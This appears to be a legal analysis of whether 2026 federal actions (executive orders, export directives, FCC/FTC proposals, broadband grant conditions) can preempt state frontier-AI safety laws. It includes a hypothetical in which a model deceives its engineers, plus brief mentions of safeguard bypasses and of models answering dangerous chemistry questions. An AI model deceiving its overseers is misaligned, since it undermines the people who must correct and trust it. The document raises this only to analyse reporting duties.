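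The president preferred to settle these claims through a voluntary international commission. According to Quimbee's summary of *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi*, the United States had also made agreements with Germany, Austria and France. None of the agreements expressly preempted state law, but the Court held five to four that California's law undercut the president's diplomacy.

A developer could argue that SB 53 has the same defect, because the federal government has chosen voluntary cooperation on frontier models while California requires disclosure, backed by penalties. But the insurance commission was part of a bargain with foreign governments, whereas the federal arrangements for AI are between agencies and companies. The Court also thought California had a weak interest in decades-old European insurance policies, and the state's interest in preventing a mass-casualty attack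 on its residents is much stronger.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that California's law should stand because no formal statement of federal policy disapproved of laws like it. Denning and Ramsey (2004) concluded in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi and Executive Preemption in Foreign Affairs* that the majority's decision owed "essentially nothing to prior cases or practice". A law review note, *Foreign Affairs Preemption*, warned that after *Garamendi* even vaguely defined federal action might displace state law.

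*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) reduced that risk. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death without telling him that he could contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated a treaty and owed him and other Mexican prisoners a review of their cases. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that the treaties did not make the ruling enforceable in American courts and that the president could not make it enforceable on his own. The Court limited *Garamendi* and similar cases to "a narrow set of circumstances", in which presidents had made agreements settling civil claims with foreign governments or nationals.

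After *Medellín*, a presidential statement that state AI laws harm the country's position against China would probably not preempt them. Even an agreement with China on testing frontier models would be a weaker basis for preemption than the agreements in *Garamendi*, because it would not settle claims. A treaty or an implementing statute would be a much safer basis.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* also affects how Congress should write any law consenting to state regulation. California argued that Congress had authorized its disclosure rule through the McCarran-Ferguson Act, the 1945 law that supports state insurance regulation. The U.S. Supreme Court majority replied that the act limited preemption under the commerce power, not under the foreign affairs power. If Congress wanted to protect state AI audits from both kinds of challenge, it would be wise to mention both powers.

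### State claims against military contractors

Many frontier developers sell to the armed forces, so they might try to borrow the defenses of military contractors. The main one comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer under state law. He argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, although the federal contract required it to open outward. The Court recognized a defense without any statute that expressly provided one. A contractor escapes liability for a design defect if three conditions hold:

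- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government about dangers it knew of.

Under *Boyle*, the defense generally fails when the manufacturer can comply with both state law and its contract. For example, if the government ordered an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity but did not specify how to build it, the manufacturer could add a safety feature required by state law and still fulfill the contract.

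In *Hencely*, the contractor Fluor sought much broader protection. Although it had allegedly violated the Army's instructions, Fluor argued that state negligence law should not apply in a combat zone at all. Justice Thomas compared its contract to the one for the air conditioner. He reasoned that a "significant conflict" with federal interests would exist only if the challenged act was in effect the military's own decision.

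The majority also held that states may regulate or tax federal contractors on the same terms as other companies unless a statute provides otherwise. Its best example was *Penn Dairies v. Milk Control Commission* (1943). During the Second World War, Pennsylvania enforced a minimum milk price against a dairy that supplied soldiers on a military base. The Army could have bought the milk for less without the rule, but Congress had not exempted its suppliers.

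Suppose the Army buys a standard commercial model, and New York sues the developer for breaking its own safety framework. The Army did not ask for the breach, so the developer, like the air-conditioner manufacturer, could not invoke *Boyle*. If the Army had instead specified a version without a safeguard that state law required, the developer could invoke *Boyle* for that version. It could not use the Army's order to justify removing the safeguard for other customers.

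Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, would have gone further in *Hencely*. He argued that the Constitution preempts any state law that substantially interferes with the federal government's conduct of foreign affairs or war. His concerns included courts second-guessing commanders and forcing the release of sensitive documents. Even this view would not obviously invalidate SB 53, because writing commercial software is very different from guarding a base in a war zone. Alito also acknowledged in a footnote that the Court unanimously refused in 2012 to treat a mismatch with federal enforcement priorities as enough to preempt one Arizona immigration requirement.

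Thomas is the only justice who took part in both *Garamendi* and *Hencely*. He joined Ginsburg's dissent in the first and wrote the majority opinion in the second. Read literally, his statement that federal restrictions must come from the Constitution or a valid statute leaves little room for preemption by executive agreement. But the *Hencely* majority did not mention *Garamendi*, which still binds lower courts.

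Congress can still change the rule for contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) suggests that Congress could preempt all combat-related suits or protect only contractors that followed specific orders. Congress has already protected contractors that carry out atomic weapons tests.

### Federal controls on models in 2026

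President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It told agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The government and the developer would choose those partners together. The order states that its framework provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

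Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic withdrew both models entirely. The government was reportedly concerned about ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic considered these bypasses minor and common to other models.

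The department did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concluded that the order most likely rested on the 2018 export control statute. That law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular buyers in China, but never so broadly. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process, according to DefenseMirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

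Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later withdrew the controls, and the models returned on July 1. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he wrote that exporting the models no longer required a license.

Meanwhile, the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied on June 26 by giving the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not want this process to become the "long-term default". The administration cleared a broad release on July 8.

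The White House says it completed the voluntary framework on August 1, but it has not published the text. The framework leaves out open models, including those from Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to learn the framework's terms, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the framework. California state senator Josh Becker filed a declaration supporting the suit.

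### Licensing in practice

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare. He had made the argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where he works. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the executive branch decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. After the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, other developers could hardly treat its requests as optional. He fears officials could secretly favor companies or political allies, and wants Congress to set rules with disclosure and judicial review.

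The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. The events fit this account well, although OpenAI has not said that it agreed because of the action against Anthropic. The Lawfare article adds that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

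However, practical control differs from legal control. Under a licensing statute, a developer that released a model without permission would break the law. OpenAI could apparently have released GPT-5.6 broadly on June 26 without breaking any published rule, though it would have risked an export order like Anthropic's. That risk can change a company's behavior, but it doesn't give the company a defense against California's attorney general.

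### Whether voluntary or secret terms can preempt

Preemption requires a source of law, so the effect of each federal action depends on whether it legally binds the developer.

| Federal action in 2026 | Public text? | Legally binding on the developer? | State law it could displace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes | No | None |
| Export order to Anthropic | No | Yes, if authorized by statute, until withdrawn | A duty to give foreign nationals access |
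| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | No | No | None |
| August framework | No | Voluntary, according to the White House | None, unless a statute or contract supports a specific term |

Conner's argument therefore does not help a developer that wants to avoid state law. If the framework is voluntary, the developer can decline to join it and obey the state. If it is compulsory in practice, it lacks a legal basis and so cannot preempt state law. A June article in Just Security notes that the executive order cites no statute that would support mandatory licensing and argues that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it.

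The federal government's best reply is that state mandates could undermine a cooperative program. A developer might share less with the NSA if it feared that California would later demand the same information. *Garamendi* gives that argument some support, but *Medellín* and *Hencely* make it weak without a statute or an international agreement. The National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the White House's March 2026 framework urges Congress to stop states from regulating AI development because of its foreign policy and national security implications. That request would be unnecessary if the federal interest already excluded the states, though it does not prove that current law allows state regulation.

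An unpublished order can still bind the company that receives it, as the one to Anthropic apparently did, and a binding order under a valid statute can displace a conflicting state duty. But the company would have to raise preemption as a defense and show the order to a judge, privately if necessary, because a judge could not find a conflict with terms the court had never seen. A state also cannot adjust its laws to federal terms it has never seen.

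### A disclosure duty that covers classified results

Suppose the NSA tests the example developer's model and finds that it can disable a certain type of power-grid equipment. The agency classifies the result and shares it with the developer. California's law requires the developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and the classified result would be relevant.

All three state laws allow redactions for national security, so a conflict would arise only if a state removed that exception or a court read it too narrowly. Federal law would then prevail, because disclosing classified defense information to unauthorized people can be a crime under the espionage statutes and the developer could not obey both governments. Sending the result to California confidentially would not solve the problem if the officials receiving it lacked security clearance.

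The conflict would cover only the protected information. The developer's own tests do not become classified just because the NSA tested the same model, so the state could still require a summary of them. The developer could probably also disclose that it had found a serious cyber risk and added safeguards, if it had learned of the risk from its own work.

An ordinary nondisclosure agreement under the voluntary framework would provide less protection. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, but New York's and Illinois's laws have no such exception. In those states, the developer might argue under *Boyle* that the government had specified the secrecy that state law forbade. That argument might fail, because *Boyle* concerned equipment that the government had bought.

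If California sued, the court might need to know what the developer withheld. The federal government could invoke the state-secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court has called "the option of last resort", to keep sensitive evidence out of court. Without that evidence, California might be unable to prove its case even if its law remained valid.

### A withdrawal order alongside state reporting duties

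In the earlier example, the developer's model deceives its engineers in March 2027, and the developer owes New York and Illinois a report within 72 hours. Suppose that on the second day the Commerce Department orders the developer to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and the developer takes the model offline.

The developer can obey all three governments because the export order controls access to the model, while the state laws require information about the incident. The states would be entitled to their reports unless a federal law or valid order prohibited particular disclosures. A federal official's request for silence would not remove that entitlement. Anthropic announced its own order on the day it received it.

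The developer might still leave some technical details out of its reports. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, even if that person works for a state agency. That would justify withholding the controlled details, but not the whole report.

A state rule that prohibited companies from refusing customers because of their citizenship would directly conflict with the export order. A developer that kept its model available to Americans could not obey both, so the state rule would give way while the order was in force.

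The answer is less clear when the federal government lifts its restriction and a state wants to keep the model offline. This conflict could arise in California if the legislature adopts the state's November recommendations, which would allow emergency shutdowns. Lutnick's statement removed the export license requirement for Anthropic's models but did not give the company a federal right to sell them in California. A state shutdown limited to Californians would therefore probably survive a challenge based on the export statute. An order that also cut off overseas customers would be harder to defend, because the state, rather than the department, would be deciding who abroad may use an American model.

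### A state ban on a model the military wants

Suppose Illinois bans the sale or operation of a model in the state because of the model's cyber capabilities, and the Army wants to use it at a base there. Illinois could not enforce the ban against the Army, because states generally cannot regulate federal agencies directly. That rule goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank.

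The developer has weaker protection. Under *Penn Dairies*, Illinois may apply a neutral law to a company that supplies the Army even if the law raises the price the Army pays. But a complete ban is a greater obstacle than a price rule. If the Army's contract specified this model and Illinois made it illegal to supply it, the state would forbid what the contract required. That conflict is close to the one in *Boyle*, and a court would probably protect the sale to the Army, but it would have no reason to protect sales to Illinois businesses.

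The federal government could remove most of the doubt by using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to fill defense orders before others. The statute also shields companies from damages and penalties for acts that result from complying. A valid order for the model would therefore protect the developer from Illinois's penalties for supplying it.

Illinois could make things more difficult by banning the training of such models in the state, because the Army might then have no finished product to order. The president would have to use the Defense Production Act to make a company create something new, and it is unclear whether the act allows that. The Army could also pay the developer to train the model in Texas, where Illinois has little power to stop it.

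## Can the president override state AI laws without Congress?

The president cannot cancel a state AI law by executive order. The president can tell federal officials to sue states, write regulations and attach conditions to grants, but each step needs its own legal authority. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, called for all three. Almost a year later, it had led to no court ruling against a state AI law, although several legislatures had weakened or shelved AI bills under federal pressure.

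### The order's instructions

In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump complained that fifty different sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, that some states make developers build "ideological bias" into models, and that some state laws regulate beyond state borders. The only example he named was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he argued might force models to "produce false results". He gave instructions to four agencies while Congress considered a national standard.

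| Agency | Instruction | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9; the department has taken part in cases in Colorado and Minnesota |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Deadline missed; no sign of a list |
| Commerce Department | Make states with listed laws ineligible for some broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Deadline missed; no sign of a decision |
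| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list, to open a proceeding | Deadline apparently not yet running |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer law preempts state laws that alter models' "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | Deadline missed; proposal issued July 1 but not final |

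Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the agencies had not completed or announced any of the three tasks due on March 11. In late June, the Washington Legal Foundation noted that Commerce still had not published its list or its broadband notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a November 29 review of the year's preemption disputes, does not mention a list.

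Much of the order depends on Commerce's list of onerous state laws. A state becomes ineligible for broadband money only if Commerce lists its law, and the FCC's 90 days start only when the list is published. The list must include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The frontier statutes do not dictate what a model tells its users, so the government would more plausibly list them as disclosure laws. A listing would express the department's opinion but would not change a developer's duties under SB 53, and it would affect California only through lost grants or a lawsuit.

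Trump also asked White House advisers to draft a law for Congress, and the draft became the March 2026 framework. His order barred the draft from proposing to preempt state laws on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI. That limit applies only to the proposal to Congress, so the order doesn't stop the Justice Department from suing over a child-safety law.

### Why an order cannot preempt by itself

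The leading case on presidential orders is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize and run most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that Truman's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that it came from neither.

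Courts now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown*. He reasoned that a president has the most power when Congress has authorized the action and the least when the action goes against Congress's express or implied will. If Congress has been silent, the president's power is less certain. Truman was in the weakest position, partly because Congress had rejected a similar seizure power in 1947.

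The version of the AI moratorium that the Senate rejected 99–1 in July 2025 is a fairly close parallel to the order, since it tied new broadband money to a pause in state AI regulation. The vote did not change the law, so agencies keep the powers that earlier statutes gave them. But after that vote, the administration would have trouble arguing that Congress had quietly approved of what the order tries to do.

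Trump's order is more cautious than Truman's. It directs federal officials, not states or companies, and requires them to act "consistent with applicable law", so the instructions themselves are probably lawful. They are also hard to challenge, because a state usually suffers no legal injury until an agency acts on them.

Because of the same caution, the order has no effect on state law. If California sued the example developer for failing to publish a safety framework, the developer could not cite the president's AI policy as a defense. The law firm Manatt makes the same point in *The Coming AI Preemption War* and describes the administration's remaining legal theories as "powerful in the abstract but fragile or untested in application".

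### What the FCC and FTC could do

An agency can preempt state law only within the powers Congress has given it, a limit the Supreme Court enforced in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The FCC had set rules for how quickly telephone companies could write off the cost of their equipment. Faster write-offs raised customers' rates, and some states wanted to use slower schedules for local service. The FCC argued that those schedules would frustrate federal policy. The Court ruled for the states because the Communications Act left local rates to them, and it held that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it power.

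The instruction to the FCC threatens California's, New York's and Illinois's laws most directly, because a federal disclosure standard would cover the same subject. In September 2025, before Trump signed the order, FCC Chairman Brendan Carr cited the Communications Act as a possible basis for preempting California- and New York-style AI rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations* (2025). After the signing, Carr said, "We're going to initiate a proceeding," but added that the agency was open-minded about the outcome, FedScoop reported.

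To preempt state AI laws, Carr would have to show that a statute about communications by wire and radio covers AI models. One section of that statute lets the FCC preempt state rules that prevent companies from offering telecommunications services. According to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*, 23 attorneys general replied that none of the state AI laws at issue was "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks". They have the better argument, because online banks also reach their users over a network, and the FCC can't set banking rules on that basis. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would decide the question without deferring to the FCC, which already lost a similar argument over state net-neutrality rules in *Mozilla*.

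The FTC has a broader statute, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices and clearly covers AI companies. On July 1, 2026, the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat a company as deceiving its customers if it secretly steered its model's answers toward an ideological goal. In its notice, the FTC (2026) gave Colorado's AI Act as an example of a state law that appears to coerce such steering, and described such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

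Colorado had replaced the act seven weeks earlier. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) treats the proposal as aimed at the revised version. But Stateline, a news service that covers state policy, reported that the legislature had already repealed the discrimination provision and that the new law regulates technology used in "consequential decisions" about consumers. If Stateline is right, the commission's main example no longer contains the provision the commission objects to.

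The FTC's theory would be weak even against the original Colorado law. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the proposal concerns outputs that a company distorts toward undisclosed objectives. A company could usually comply with both state and federal law by adjusting its model as the state required and telling users. The FTC would then have to argue that the state law obstructs the purpose of Section 5, a purpose Congress stated in very general terms long before AI existed.

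A policy statement also has less legal force than a regulation. It describes how the FTC intends to enforce the law, but it does not bind courts, and under *Wyeth* courts need not defer to an agency's conclusion that federal law preempts state law. Through a longer procedure, the FTC could write a binding rule against specific deceptive practices. That rule could displace a state law that actually required deception, but not one that required developers to publish a safety framework or report a dangerous incident.

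Comments closed on July 31. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argued that the proposal violates the First Amendment, exceeds the FTC's authority and cannot preempt laws that Congress has not displaced. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a comment for 21 attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

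### Conditions on broadband money

The order would withhold leftover federal broadband money from states with listed AI laws. The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with about $42 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, later made states favor the cheapest bids, and about $21 billion was left over. Under the program's original rules, states could spend this "non-deployment" money on related services such as telehealth, job training and digital literacy, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*.

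NTIA has repeatedly put off the decision. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported the first postponement of the March guidance. In June, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship" but that the agency had made "no final decision" on the AI condition. Representative Doris Matsui of California replied that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

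NTIA's September notice opened another round of construction grants for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, but left other uses to "subsequent guidance" (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). The order's ban, as written, does not apply to construction money. The new round could take as long as 277 days. One outside estimate in Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) put its cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion for the administration to withhold. A bipartisan group of senators was still pressing for the remaining guidance on September 30 (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

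If NTIA imposed the AI condition, states would first object that Congress never authorized it. The Constitution gives the spending power to Congress, so an agency needs statutory authority to add a condition. The Ninth Circuit applied that principle in *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), which held that, without authorization from Congress, the president could not use an executive order to withhold grants from places that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement. NTIA could reply that the 2021 law lets it approve states' plans and other uses of the money. But the power to approve a use of a grant, such as telehealth, is quite different from a power to exclude a state because of its AI laws.

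Even Congress faces limits when it attaches conditions to grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Under *Dole*, a condition must serve the general welfare, relate to the purpose of the grant and not require a state to violate the Constitution. Congress must also write the condition clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting.

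The AI condition would probably fail the clarity requirement, since states joined BEAD under a statute that did not mention AI laws. Its relation to the grant is also doubtful. Trump seems to have anticipated this objection, because the order requires NTIA to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects and the AI services that run on fast networks. Useful AI services do make faster networks more valuable, but this connection is much weaker than the one in *Dole*, where a higher drinking age would make the federally funded highways safer.

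A large enough threat to a state's funding can also be coercive. In *Sebelius*, seven justices held that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's existing funding for Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, if the state refused to expand the program. States stood to lose more than 10 percent of their budgets, compared with less than half of one percent for South Dakota in *Dole*.

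Missouri could reportedly lose about $900 million under the AI condition, which is less than 2 percent of one year's state budget of around $50 billion. That would be a serious loss, but it is much closer to *Dole* than to *Sebelius*. States would have a better chance of winning by arguing lack of authorization than by arguing coercion.

The order also tells every federal agency to determine whether it can attach conditions about state AI laws to its discretionary grants. For example, an agency might require California to promise not to enforce SB 53 while the grant lasts. Some grant statutes give agencies more discretion than the BEAD law does, so courts would have to examine these conditions program by program.

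### The task force and the Colorado case

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force in a Department of Justice memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the president's policy, on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. A judge would consider only those grounds, so a state law can contradict the president's policy and still be valid.

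The first target was Colorado's 2024 act, which required developers and businesses to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintended differences in effect between groups. But the act exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. xAI sued to block it before it took effect, and the Justice Department intervened with a claim under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. The combination of the requirement and the exemption was most exposed to such a claim, because the state appeared to tolerate some unequal treatment by race or sex while penalizing other kinds.

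No court ruled on either claim. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but they were not the only cause. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act, and the legislature had already postponed it once. The case also offers little guidance on frontier laws, because SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 neither classify people by race or sex nor regulate discrimination. The department would need a different claim against them.

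### The Minnesota case

Minnesota's House File 1606 bans "nudification" technology, which generates realistic images of a person's intimate parts not shown in the original picture. Each violation can cost $500,000. xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the ban restricts speech because of its content and covers too much lawful expression. The Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets it give the court its views without becoming a party.

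AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a case summary by Pamela Chestek, reports that a judge twice refused to block Minnesota's law. On July 31 the judge declined to block it temporarily, partly because xAI had asked only three days before the law took effect. On September 4 the judge denied a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement against xAI while the case continued. xAI had waited about three months after Minnesota enacted the law, and the judge found no irreparable harm. The balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state.

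The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim, so the decision does not establish that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed the same day. The Eighth Circuit could uphold the denial because of the delay, without deciding the free-speech question.

The ruling suggests that a developer that wants to stop the New York or Illinois frontier law before January 1, 2027 could hurt its chances by waiting to sue. Both laws were final by July, so a developer that sued in late December would have waited longer than xAI did. Courts in those states do not have to follow the Minnesota judge, but a long delay commonly counts against a request for emergency relief.

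There is no sign so far of a suit against any of the three frontier statutes. Broadband Breakfast's November review mentions only the Colorado suits. A small private case could have escaped notice, but a Justice Department suit against SB 53 would have been major news. Manatt expected the task force to consider challenging California's law as compelled speech. A developer would be the most natural plaintiff for that claim, because developers have to publish the documents. The department could support such a suit, as it supported xAI, or it could sue California over interstate commerce and face the difficulties that *Ross* created.

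In November the Justice Department formed another AI task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). It is unclear whether the new task force will affect the older one's work against state laws.

### Pressure without a ruling

The administration has had more success with state legislators than with judges. On March 24, 2026, Tennessee state senator Ken Yager, a Republican, presented Senate Bill 2171 to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill would have regulated large frontier models and companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners. Two weeks later he supported an amendment that removed the frontier-model rules. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* attributes the change to White House intervention and reports that the administration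 opposed California-style safety requirements but let states go ahead with chatbot rules to protect children.

In Missouri, opponents of a broad AI liability bill pointed to the $900 million in broadband money that the state might lose. MultiState also reports that frontier AI bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah stalled or changed after federal pressure. State bills often fail for local reasons, so White House pressure may not be the only cause. Tennessee is the clearest example of federal influence because the sponsor dropped half of his bill and kept the half that the administration accepted.

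None of this required a valid funding condition. A Missouri legislator had to weigh the uncertain benefit of an AI bill against a possible loss of money for rural internet, and could not ask a court whether the threat was lawful until NTIA carried it out. The missed deadlines may have helped the administration, because the risk remained while states had no published notice to challenge. There is no evidence that NTIA delayed for that reason, and the agency said in March that it needed time to review comments.

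The threat was much less effective in states led by Democrats. New York and Illinois both enacted their frontier laws after Trump signed the order. Illinois did so even though it was one of two states whose main broadband plans were still awaiting final federal approval. The other was California, which also later passed more AI laws. At the June hearing, Representative Nanette Barragán of California said it was "a little hard to believe" that politics had not affected the sequence of approvals. Roth denied that anyone had told her to slow California's application or that the state faced a different standard.

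California eventually accepted its broadband money but disputed conditions that affected its telecommunications rules. Neenan reported on November 3 that the state still wanted to enforce net neutrality and its rule on carriers of last resort, which must serve any customer in their area (*California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, 2026). About $1.4 billion was at stake, and the state's letter did not sway NTIA (Neenan, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, 2026). The dispute did not concern AI laws, but if NTIA adopts the AI condition, California could again accept the money and contest the terms.

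## Which government is better placed to manage catastrophic risk?

The federal government could manage catastrophic risk better than any state because it has intelligence agencies, diplomats and authority over the whole national market, but it has so far made little use of these. Its main civilian testing body is small and relies on companies to volunteer, and it reviews new models under terms that are not public. California, New York and Illinois have binding laws but few ways to check what developers tell them. Much of the policy dispute comes from comparing what one level of government could do with what the other has done.

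### Specialist testers and classified information

To judge whether a model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, a tester has to know which steps usually defeat amateurs, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. *Careers at CAISSI*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, presents the center as well placed for this work, citing its close partnerships with national-security agencies and its "reputation for technical excellence". (The administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, also credits the center with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions.

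Federal agencies outside NIST do most of the classified testing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of cyber, biological and chemical risks and coordinate with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. No state has comparable access to these agencies.

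For the center's first test developed with the company Scale AI, experts wrote 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, and Scale tried them on about 30 frontier models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), models generally got about half the answers right, and the best got about two-thirds. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. The government chose the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them. The test came 20 months after the partnership was announced. A state could hire Scale too, but it would have less knowledge of its own for judging the results.

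The center's most obvious weakness is its small budget. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and Transformer puts the center's total funding for the year at about $15 million, including part of a federal loan. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill to authorize $20 million a year for the center. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it.

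The center has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). At the end of September, NIST listed six teams at the center, and none was hiring.

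Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This comparison is imperfect because CAISI may have reported findings privately. More fundamentally, no developer or federal agency has to act on what CAISI finds, and a developer can refuse to let CAISI test its model. From 2028 a large developer won't be able to refuse an Illinois audit, but the auditor will check the company's compliance and won't have to test the model for dangerous abilities.

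### Secret tests and secret reports

Some secrecy about test results is necessary, but the administration has also withheld the rules of its review. On October 30 the White House cyber office responded to Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the August framework by refusing to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the office's index of 30 documents, which total 60 pages and include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The office invoked exemptions for classified information, material protected by other statutes, and privileged internal documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

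*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large AI companies have read the federal review framework but most open-source developers have not. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review is strict enough to replace state rules, or whether it treats rival companies equally.

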